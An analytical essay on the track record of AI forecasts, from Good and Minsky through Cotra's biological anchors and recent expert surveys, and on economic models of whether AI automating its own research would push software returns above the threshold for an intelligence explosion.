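Forecasts that keep putting AI the same number of years away don't prove that forecasters are guessing carelessly. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 3.4 per cent chance of arriving each year until it arrives, which gives it about a 50 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years. If it hasn't arrived after 20 years, they can consistently make the same forecast again. This is an odd view for anyone who watches the field closely, though, because it means that nothing they learned in those 20 years changed their estimate.

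### Checking the originals

Muehlhauser (2016), working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, looked up the original sources of many early forecasts. He concluded that the enthusiasm of 1956 to 1973 was real but that people often exaggerate it.

Good's forecasts are among the best data, because he wrote them down himself, usually gave a margin of error, and kept to nearly the same event. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which means between about 1972 and 1989. He expected an intelligence explosion to follow. In 1962 he put this at 1978 and the cost at $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 his date for an ultraintelligent machine was 1994, give or take ten years. His date had moved 16 years later in eight years, and no such machine existed by 2004, the end of his last range.

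In his 1962 forecast, Good also wrote that the main problem was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought many times the expense would then probably produce the intelligence of a baby, and a small percentage more would produce that of the baby Newton. This implies a very steep rise in intelligence after the lizard, but he had no measurements to support it.

A much more famous forecast is much weaker evidence. Darrach's 1970 Life magazine article, *Shaky, the first electronic person*, quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years". The machine would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months and have incalculable powers a few months later. If Minsky had said this, it would be a clear example of a failed threshold claim, because it includes a date, a jump and self-feeding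 growth.

Minsky immediately denied making the forecast in Darrach's article and later called it made up. Bert Raphael, who helped lead the robot project in the article, said Darrach described things he had never seen. The article also misspells the robot's name, Shakey, and calls Turing "Ronald". Even so, Darrach's forecast went into the database of 95 predictions as one that rested on expert authority.

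Minsky was not a cautious forecaster, even without the quotation he denied. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, and the rapid self-improvement in the quotation resembles what he had written in 1966. Discounting the quotation does remove the date of three to eight years, which is the part people usually repeat.

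Muehlhauser also defends Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer who wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and some kinds of problem solving, so Muehlhauser doubts that he meant general intelligence. But even if machines were better at every job, people would still have a comparative advantage in the jobs where they were least far behind. The context therefore softens Simon's forecast about employment more than his forecast about technology, and the technology forecast was wrong.

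### Who makes forecasts

Most early AI publications contain no forecast of how fast the field would progress. People who did publish a date had usually chosen to, and those with a surprising view have more reason to do so. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is a version of the same collection without duplicates, survey averages or forecasts about other things, which leaves 65 forecasts. AI Impacts found that surveys of similar people gave dates roughly a decade later than these public statements. The sample is also narrow. By Muehlhauser's count, 46 of the 65 forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close network of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012.

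The forecasts in the oldest known survey were more cautious than the famous quotations. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to AI. Asked when computers would reach adult human intelligence, 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent said more than 50. Michie wrote that such forecasts had no objective basis.

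AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* reports that the median answer in Michie's survey was the 50-year option, or 2022, which is no more optimistic than many surveys four decades later. There were apparently only five options, so people who expected 35 years had to round, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that little is known about how the pollsters chose respondents. But all six public statements from before 1980 in the cleaned collection predicted AI in less than 30 years. A history that relied on those six would make the field look more optimistic than the survey does.

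Some well-known scientists were also cautious in print. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". In 1961 he had suggested that tasks such as recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different kind of computer, in which groups of components perform a function together and no single component has a simple job. This fairly describes the neural networks that later did both tasks, though Shannon did not expect spectacular results from such networks within a decade or two.

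### Forecasts from computing power

At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said the IBM 704 might need only a larger memory to be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, although he doubted it. John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long they would have to wait to find out. Muehlhauser points out that a 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times as fast as an IBM 704.

Later forecasters tried to answer Pierce by extending the trend in computing power until it matched an estimate for the brain. Muehlhauser's sources contain only three forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, and all three used this method. Two were by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children* (1988), he put the brain at about 10 trillion calculations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach this speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030.

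He was right about supercomputers but too cautious about personal computers, since graphics cards costing less than $1,000 passed 10 trillion calculations a second by 2017. The machines were not intelligent when they reached that speed, which counts against the idea that this much computing power is sufficient, though it may still be necessary.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's computing power by about 2019, but a machine to pass the Turing test only by 2029. He allowed the ten years in between for developing the software. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that interrogators took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of five-minute conversations, although Kurzweil had a longer and harder test in mind.

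Armstrong and Sotala object that this kind of forecast treats AI as a matter of steady work. People can predict steady work quite well, as the long record of faster chips shows, but not new ideas. Forecasters who rely on faster chips therefore have to show that AI needs no new ideas, and few tried. Armstrong and Sotala's example of an insight that is hard to date in advance was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

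Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", also for Open Philanthropy, is the most careful forecast of this type. She used three steps:

1. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level system with the methods of 2020. Her anchors included the computation in a human brain and, at the top, the 10⁴⁵ operations that all animal brains might have performed during evolution. She gave each anchor a weight.
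2. She estimated how fast "effective" computation would grow. This combines spending, the price of chips and progress in algorithms, which lets the same chips achieve more.
3. She found when the supply would reach the required amount, and the middle of her range fell in the 2050s.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast using a scorecard by John Crox. Cotra had roughly predicted the growth in spending and the fall in chip prices, but effective computation grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she expected. Most of the error came from her estimate of algorithmic progress, the part of the model on which she had said she spent the least time. Her main source was a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a fixed result fell 44-fold in seven years, an efficiency gain of about 70 per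 cent a year. She lowered this to about 30 per cent because she thought broader tasks might improve more slowly, but the later estimate is 200 per cent.

A simple calculation shows why this mattered so much. Suppose the required amount is 10¹² times what was available in 2020. Reaching it takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, and about 12 years at 10.7-fold growth. A tenfold error in the required amount moves the date by only one or two years. Forecasts like this are therefore much more sensitive to a poor guess about the rate of growth than to a poor guess about the threshold.

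It also means that events have tested only half of Cotra's model. Crox put the new growth rates into a later version and got a date of 2030. The review treats this as a success because it matches what many people in the field now expect. But those expectations are also forecasts, and nobody has confirmed that any of the anchors is the right amount of compute.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

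In recent years many forecasters have underestimated AI progress, although most histories of AI forecasting are about optimists. In 2016 Grace asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach each of 32 milestones, and in 2022 she asked a new group the same questions. Alexander scored both surveys in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023. The 2016 researchers had placed six milestones too early and six too late. The 2022 group did much worse. All nine of the milestones that machines had reached came earlier than the median forecast, and the researchers had given eight of them less than a 10 per cent chance of coming so early.

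Some of the nine had already happened before the 2022 survey, which may have confused people. But five came with ChatGPT, three months after the survey closed, and the forecasts for those were between four and ten years. Alexander suspects that many researchers think in distances instead of dates, so a task that sounds moderately hard is always about six years away. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later, halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same distance.

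The longest-range forecasts have been the least accurate. In 2016 the median forecast for a machine that could prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal was 2066, and in 2022 it was 2037. Machines were doing this by 2026. Some forecasts of human-level AI also had little thought behind them. In 2016 the median answer was 2061 when Grace asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 when she asked about machines that could do every occupation.

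Forecasts one year ahead have been better. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, scored the forecasts that 421 people had made for the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the group was unusually optimistic.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
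| Fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Four of the five test scores came within 13 percentage points of the forecasts. Progress was very fast, but people who followed the trends mostly predicted it, which is some evidence against a large unexpected jump in those skills that year. The cybersecurity result is not clear evidence of a jump either, because some forecasters had not extended the existing trend and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores.

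Longer-range forecasts have since moved in both directions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that the median expert forecast for machines better than people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart. Eli Lifland, who forecasts self-improving AI, moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2035 during 2025, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*. Like Good, Lifland moved his date later, but he published reasons for each change, including corrections to his model. Sarma and colleagues conclude that too few long-range forecasts have come due for anyone to know how much to trust the methods behind them.

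### The argument from failure

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most substantial early case against the optimists in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He later called their central mistake the first-step fallacy, the assumption that success with a simple system is a first step towards an intelligent one. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

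Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's report to be weak but judged it largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, also credit Dreyfus with being right on many points. At the time, Papert wrote a scathing response, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, in which he objected that although being human does not feel like being a computer, this feeling shows nothing about what computers can do. Dreyfus also wrote loosely about what a "digital computer" could not do when he meant a computer programmed in the style of the day. That he was right about those programs is therefore weak evidence about neural networks that learn from text.

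The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell updated the argument in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), which lists four fallacies behind the field's repeated disappointments. They are the beliefs that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, that tasks people find easy are easy for machines, that a program does what the human word for it suggests, and that intelligence is all in the brain. The first criticism has become harder to apply to language models, since the same kind of network, trained in much the same way, now translates, writes programs and proves theorems.

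Dreyfus and Mitchell deny that small successes add up to general intelligence. People who believe in a threshold also expect small systems to fall short, so poor results from those systems fit both views. Dreyfus and Mitchell's argument does undermine the inference that a threshold must be near because a small system did something impressive, as when Minsky wrote in 1966 that programs were "not quite smart enough" to improve themselves.

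A blunter version of the argument is that current threshold claims will fail because all the earlier ones did. Its strength depends on whether those failures had a common cause, and their technical causes differed. AM ran out of useful concepts, Cyc needed people to check what it learned, and the perceptron had only one trained layer. A new system may have none of these faults. But the forecasters did share a problem, since almost none of them got any feedback. Armstrong and Sotala cite research showing that experts judge well when they soon find out whether they were right, and badly otherwise. This is a good reason to distrust a confident date for general intelligence today, but it is little evidence about whether a threshold exists.

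The sample of failures is also biased, because people retell the Life quotation more often than Shannon's caution. A list of successes can be just as misleading. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews says he dismissed worries about advanced AI as a journalist in 2015 but now has much more trust in the people who had them. He names several whose bets on the technology paid off, but also points to the Extropians, a group of futurists whose speculations often went badly wrong. When the writer Dan Luu scored old predictions, he took his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing them by their results.

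Another reply is that failures always come before the first success. Enrico Fermi's team built a series of subcritical piles before one sustained a chain reaction in December 1942. A count of successes alone would have given no reason to expect that pile to work, but the team had measured how close each earlier pile came and could calculate roughly how large the next one had to be. Nobody had such a measurement for AM or Cyc, so their failures did not show whether the next attempt would come closer to success.

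Other technologies give some idea of how often large jumps happen. AI Impacts found ten events that each produced, on at least one measure, more than a century's worth of progress at the previous rate, along with 53 smaller or less certain cases. Nuclear weapons were among the ten because they greatly increased the energy released per unit weight of explosive. These cases show that large jumps are possible, but AI Impacts searched specifically for them, so the count doesn't give the rate for a technology chosen at random.

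Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), assumes that AI's general ability will not make large jumps while computing power and research effort rise gradually. Shah and colleagues still think progress could become very fast in calendar time, because AI might make those inputs grow faster.

### Ten ranges of size

A small calculation shows what a run of failures can prove. Suppose there is an even chance that a threshold exists, and that if it does, it is equally likely to lie in any of ten ranges of size. Then of 100 equally likely worlds, 50 have no threshold, five have one in the first range, five have one in the second, and so on. If the first four ranges pass without a jump, 20 worlds are ruled out. Of the 80 that remain, 30 have a threshold, and in five of those it lies in the next range.

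| Ranges passed without a jump | Chance that a threshold exists | Chance that it lies in the next range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 6.25% |
| 8 | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| 9 | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Each failure makes it less likely that the threshold exists, but more likely that it lies in the next range if it does. Sceptics and believers can therefore both cite the same four failures as support. The overall chance that the next range holds a threshold rises only slightly, from 5 to 6.25 per cent.

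These numbers depend heavily on the initial chance of a threshold. If that chance is 10 per cent instead of 50, four failures lower it to about 6 per cent, and the chance that the threshold lies in the next range is only about 1 per cent.

The result also depends on the assumption that the threshold is equally likely to lie in any of the ranges. Suppose instead that in 40 of the 50 worlds with a threshold, it lies in one of the first four ranges, perhaps because the mechanism should work at modest sizes. Four failures then reduce the chance that a threshold exists to 17 per cent. The chance that it lies in the next range is 2.8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the first range at the start. Someone who confidently expected an early jump should therefore lose much more faith in the threshold than someone who believed in it but had no idea where it would be.

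The calculation also assumes that people would notice a jump. If they would miss half of all jumps because the tests are too easy or the scores too coarse, the chance that a threshold exists falls only to 44 per cent. The calculation further assumes that the ten ranges cover every possible size. If the threshold could lie beyond the tenth range, no number of failures within the ten can rule it out.

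The largest assumption is that there is one threshold in a fixed place. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace instead assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success. It gives the next trial a one in two chance before any trials and a one in six chance after four failures, so under this rule failure makes success on the next attempt less likely. The ten ranges suit a single design that keeps growing, such as Cyc or a family of language models, while Laplace's rule suits a question such as how often people who announce a threshold turn out to be right.

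In either case, only attempts that reached the stated amount count, which excludes several of Cyc's missed dates.

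## Self-improving AI as a claim about critical mass

The main threshold argument of 2026 concerns AI that does AI research. Better AI speeds up the research, which in turn produces better AI. If the returns to software research, r, exceed 1, this loop keeps speeding up progress without any more people or chips. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion described the same loop but left out this condition. Economists have derived the threshold from explicit assumptions, and their estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

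### Where the condition comes from

Software efficiency, S, is the amount of useful work that AI gets out of a given set of chips. R is the total amount of research on AI software to date. The simplest model makes two assumptions:

1. Efficiency equals cumulative research to the power r, or S = Rʳ. Doubling R therefore multiplies S by 2ʳ.
2. AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, so twice the efficiency means twice as much research each month.

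For S to double, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the AI is also doing research twice as fast as it was one doubling earlier. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives the length of each doubling compared with the last:

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

If the first doubling takes six months, the next nine go as follows:

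| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 29 months | 12.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2 months | 3.1 years |

At r = 1.2 the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into about 4.6 years. Real software can't improve forever, so the model must fail before then. At r = 0.8 every generation of AI still builds a better one, as Good expected, but each improvement takes longer than the last.

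Near the threshold, the two cases are hard to tell apart. A thousandfold improvement (ten doublings) takes about 5.9 years at r = 0.95 and 4.3 years at r = 1.05.

### The Forethought papers

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that better software on existing chips might be enough for an intelligence explosion. It answers a common objection from sceptics, that an explosion would have to wait for new chips, which take a long time to design and build. The paper was the first of two on the question that the research organisation Forethought published that year.

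Eth and Davidson considered AI that can do all the work of AI research, and compared past growth in software efficiency with past growth in the number of researchers. For language models, the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed standard had halved about every 8 months, and the cost of running a model had halved about every 3.6 months, so they settled on a doubling time of roughly six months for both kinds of efficiency. Efficiency had probably grown faster than the number of researchers, which implies that r is above 1. The argument requires only ordinary improvements that feed back into research, not a jump in ability.

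The rates varied widely between fields. Training efficiency doubled about every 16 months in image recognition but every 25 days, over a short period, in the video game Dota. Nearly half of all types of algorithm had hardly improved in several decades. A value of r from one field may therefore not hold in another.

Davidson and Thomas Houlden built a fuller model in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their median estimate for r was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and they put the chance that progress would accelerate after AI took over the research at about 60 per cent. In their model, the outcome also depends heavily on two other quantities.

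One is the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research. They imagined replacing every human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That would be 900 times as much labour, but experiments would still need computing power, so they expected software progress to become only about 8 times as fast, with a range of 2 to 32.

This boost does not require r to exceed 1. Suppose efficiency had been doubling every three months, as they assume, and r is 0.8. The first doubling after the boost takes about 11 days, and each later one takes 1.19 times as long as the one before. Progress slows to its old speed only after 12 doublings, a 4,000-fold improvement. In this example, a subcritical system makes three years of software progress in about 14 months.

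The other quantity is how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. Davidson and Houlden guessed that efficiency could still rise by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. In their model, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of efficiency and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the possible doublings, when efficiency has risen between 10-fold and about 460-fold. Progress can therefore accelerate at first and then slow down while most of the possible improvement remains.

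Overall, they estimated a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of AI progress in under one year, and a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years of progress in that time. They called these numbers a back-of-the-envelope calculation that relied heavily on guesswork.

### Other places to put the threshold

Growth outside the software loop can also feed back into research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which an advance in one sector helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if all these loops together outweigh diminishing returns. The economy as a whole could be above the threshold even if software research had an r below 1. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite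 output within six years. But the wider loops are probably slower than the software loop because they depend on investment and construction.

The simplest model takes for granted that research grows in step with efficiency. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, split that assumption into parts that researchers can measure separately. Their loop has three links:

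1. More research effort makes software more efficient.
2. More efficient software makes AI more capable.
3. More capable AI adds to research effort.

Each link has a strength, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1 per cent. The loop keeps accelerating if the three strengths multiply to more than 1. Automating all AI research is therefore not sufficient, because progress could still slow down if one link were weak.

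Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, came closest to Turing's picture of ideas that prompt other ideas. His reproduction number is the effect of an improvement on later research divided by how much harder the improvement makes further progress:

reproduction number = χ × a ÷ σ

Here a is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of research, χ is the share of this gain that remains after testing and deployment, and σ is the rate at which progress gets harder. With a = 3, χ = 0.5 and σ = 2, the number is 0.75, and gains shrink from one generation of AI to the next. If χ rises to 0.8, the number is 1.2, and gains grow. A laboratory could therefore cross the threshold by getting better at checking and using what its models produce, even if the models were no more capable.

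Burtsev also found that a group of laboratories can be supercritical when none of its members is. If each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own work, and each improvement at one also leads to an average of 0.4 improvements at the other, the reproduction number for the pair is 1.1. Measuring r inside one laboratory could therefore miss that the group is supercritical.

Burtsev's model includes a delay before an improvement helps with the next one. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and the delay is six months, the extra gains can grow by at most 50% every six months, however many researchers there are. Burtsev chose his values to illustrate the mechanism, so his scenarios are not evidence about where AI stands now.

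In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objected to models that treat research as a single quantity, because they imply that enough first-year students can always replace one outstanding researcher. Tadepalli separated capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Each has its own returns, and both must exceed 1 for an intelligence explosion.

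If only efficiency improves fast enough, the tasks that still need people slow everything else down. If capability improves fast enough but efficiency does not, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and the number of automated researchers grows too slowly. An r that measures only efficiency can therefore be above 1 without an explosion.

### Estimates of r

If software efficiency has grown steadily, r is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Tadepalli collected the published estimates, all of which come from past growth of this kind:

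| Data | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli's pooled estimates, mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Computer vision, Forethought, August 2025 | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Several fields, Forethought, March 2025 | None given | 1 to 4 |

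Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. Tadepalli's own figure rests on a small difference between two growth rates. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grew about 2.4-fold.

The efficiency figure pools four sources that disagree widely. One, based on the falling price of running language models, gives efficiency growth of a factor of 3.2 a year. Another counts only improvements that work equally well in small and large models, and gives about 9 per cent a year. With the same staff growth, the first implies an r of about 1.4 and the second about 0.1.

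Staff are also only part of the input to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models and that the world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold a year. If computing power accounts for the other two-thirds of research effort and grew at that rate, total inputs grew about threefold a year, and Tadepalli's r falls from 1.07 to 0.85.

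Tadepalli's estimate for capability returns is 3.45, much further above the threshold, but its range runs from 0.60 to 8.22. He based it on METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can do. He assumed that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and that long tasks become rarer at a regular rate. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the length automates about 60 per cent of the remaining work. There is no official list of research tasks to check the assumptions against, and some short tasks may be harder to automate than long ones.

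Tadepalli drew random values for all the uncertain inputs 200,000 times. In 49 per cent of the draws, both kinds of returns exceeded 1. He warned that the data are too poor to treat this figure as the probability of an explosion. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

Cunningham and colleagues reached a less favourable result. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and calculated that the loop would sustain an acceleration if each extra point added at least 15 per cent to research effort. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, so the increase was about 9 per cent a point, below the 15 per cent required.

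Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, which would put the true figure further below the threshold. But the figure is an average, so recent gains per point may have been larger. If the whole fourfold gain had come over the last eight points, each would have added 19 per cent.

The threshold depends on how fast software has progressed. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate that it grows tenfold. With the tenfold figure and the same growth in research effort, the required gain falls from 15 per cent a point to about 7, and the 9 per cent is enough. The calculation therefore does not show which side of the threshold AI is on.

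Better data would help, because AI companies do not publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers, and the computing power behind most models since 2024 is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. This would be expensive, though less so with AI labour in place of people. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. A separate trial could measure how much research improves when people get a more capable model.

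### How much AI research AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the reason to look inside companies is that public tests measure what a model can do, but not how much it speeds up the development of the next one. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. According to Tadepalli, the company sorted its work into 378 categories and weighted each by the staff time spent on it, but did not publish the list or the separate ratings.

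Even if Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and took no staff time, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. This assumes that people moved to the remaining 74 per cent and that every part of the work is necessary. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements of the tasks that AI can complete. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of those tasks doubled every four months in METR's original results, and some abilities were still improving exponentially in the update. The models were weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the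 designs useful.

Models' weakness at choosing good research questions is serious because this is a large part of AI research. But models already make some research decisions better than people do. In Anthropic's comparison, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025.

METR also studied the loop inside a company, using privileged access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's blog post about the assessment, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the main result was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR found no bottleneck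 that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached these conclusions.

### Why faster research does not show that r exceeds 1

The pace can double on either side of the threshold. If research effort grows threefold a year and r is 0.8, efficiency grows about 2.4-fold a year. If research effort starts growing ninefold a year while r stays at 0.8, efficiency eventually grows 5.8-fold a year, so it doubles twice as often.

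Effort has been growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report that the number of staff at the leading laboratories roughly doubled or tripled each year, and that OpenAI increased the share of its research computing power used by AI for coding 100-fold in six months. That share cannot keep growing at this rate, because it cannot exceed 100%.

New methods can also speed up progress for a time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates a clear acceleration to about the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, before AI did much AI research. That acceleration may be strongest in programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and train on the results.

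In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separated these explanations. He concluded that AI would automate its own research sooner than he had thought, but became only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. More capable models had clearly added a lot of research labour. The twofold acceleration also counts against the view that extra labour is nearly useless without more computing power. But a shortage of computing power could still appear later, when there is much more AI labour for each chip.

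A better sign would be that each doubling takes less time than the last while staff and computing power stay fixed. This would have to continue for several doublings, because automation can give a single large boost even when r is below 1.

### Bottlenecks and other objections

Good published his argument in 1965, and sixty years later there had been no intelligence explosion. This is little evidence about r, because people did almost all AI research for nearly all of that time and the loop was barely running. But it is evidence against the expectation that the loop would start easily. EURISKO ran a version of the loop in the early 1980s and ran short of good new heuristics.

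Other technologies also have feedback loops. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which power the tools for designing better chips. Chips improved enormously for decades, but only with a growing number of researchers, as we would expect if r were below 1. Software research would differ if AI could completely replace its human researchers.

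#### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, so more researchers with the same number of chips may wait longer for results. A common model of this gives labour and computing power fixed weights that add up to 1. When computing power stops growing, r is multiplied by labour's weight. If that weight is a third, like labour's share of training costs, the highest central estimate in the table falls from 1.89 to 0.63.

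Interviews with researchers suggest the opposite. Forethought reports that AI researchers expected to work only 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. In the same kind of model, this gives computing power a weight of about 0.22 and labour a weight of 0.78, which lowers the estimate of 1.89 only to about 1.5. The argument about bottlenecks therefore depends heavily on the weight given to computing power, which one side bases on spending and the other on researchers' expectations about a situation they have not experienced. Direct attempts to measure how well labour can replace computing power have been inconclusive.

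Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same chips. This helps if they can learn what they need from small models. If each new idea has to work in the largest model of the day, and the largest model keeps growing, the gain disappears.

#### Improvements that need larger models

Much past progress in software may have depended on larger models. Tadepalli cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues that broke down a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit grows with the scale of training contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else a factor of about 2.6. If that holds in general, AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would find far fewer improvements than past progress suggests.

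Cunningham and colleagues reply that computing power was growing quickly throughout this period, so researchers had good reason to look for methods that suited larger models. If that growth stopped, researchers might look for other kinds of improvement and find them. This reply is plausible, but it is untested because no leading laboratory has had to try this.

#### Time and order

Some research has to happen in sequence. If an experiment takes a month and its result determines the next one, a million researchers can't finish both in a week. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* applies this objection to the standard model, in which more researchers always mean faster progress. Like Burtsev's delay, limits on parallel work don't necessarily stop an acceleration, but they rule out its most extreme versions, such as decades of progress in a few days.

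#### Skills that are hard to check

Training on automatically checked answers has driven much of AI's progress in coding and mathematics. Newsroom America reports that this method is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Someone can therefore take automated AI research seriously and still doubt that it will lead to superintelligence.

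METR's failed test designs fit this argument. But r could still be above 1 for skills that are easy to check, and AI could improve very quickly inside a few companies while hospitals and schools took years to use it. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration like this is more likely in the near term than a broad one, because the loop needs only the skills that improve AI.

If AI speeds up only part of AI research, the acceleration may not last. Suppose training involves two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing power for that step to nothing, training becomes only twice as efficient. Further progress then depends on people improving the other step. For self-improvement to continue, AI would also have to learn to do the research that is hardest to check.

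In August 2025 METR asked two groups how likely it was that the growth rate of effective computing power, which includes software efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among people with a strong forecasting record. Both groups answered before AI's share of research rose sharply in 2026, so their estimates are probably out of date.

### Scoring the claim

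The condition r > 1 clearly answers the scoring questions about quantity, amount and mechanism. The amount follows from the mechanism, so anyone who rejects the amount can identify the assumption they think is wrong. Lenat's million frames, by contrast, came from estimates of what people know, with no theory of why learning should take off at that size. The expected change is equally definite, since each doubling of efficiency should take less time than the last if staff and chips stay fixed.

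The six years in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues depend on a level of automation that AI has not reached, and the condition does not specify when it will. A forecaster could be right about r and wrong by decades about when AI takes over the research, or the reverse.

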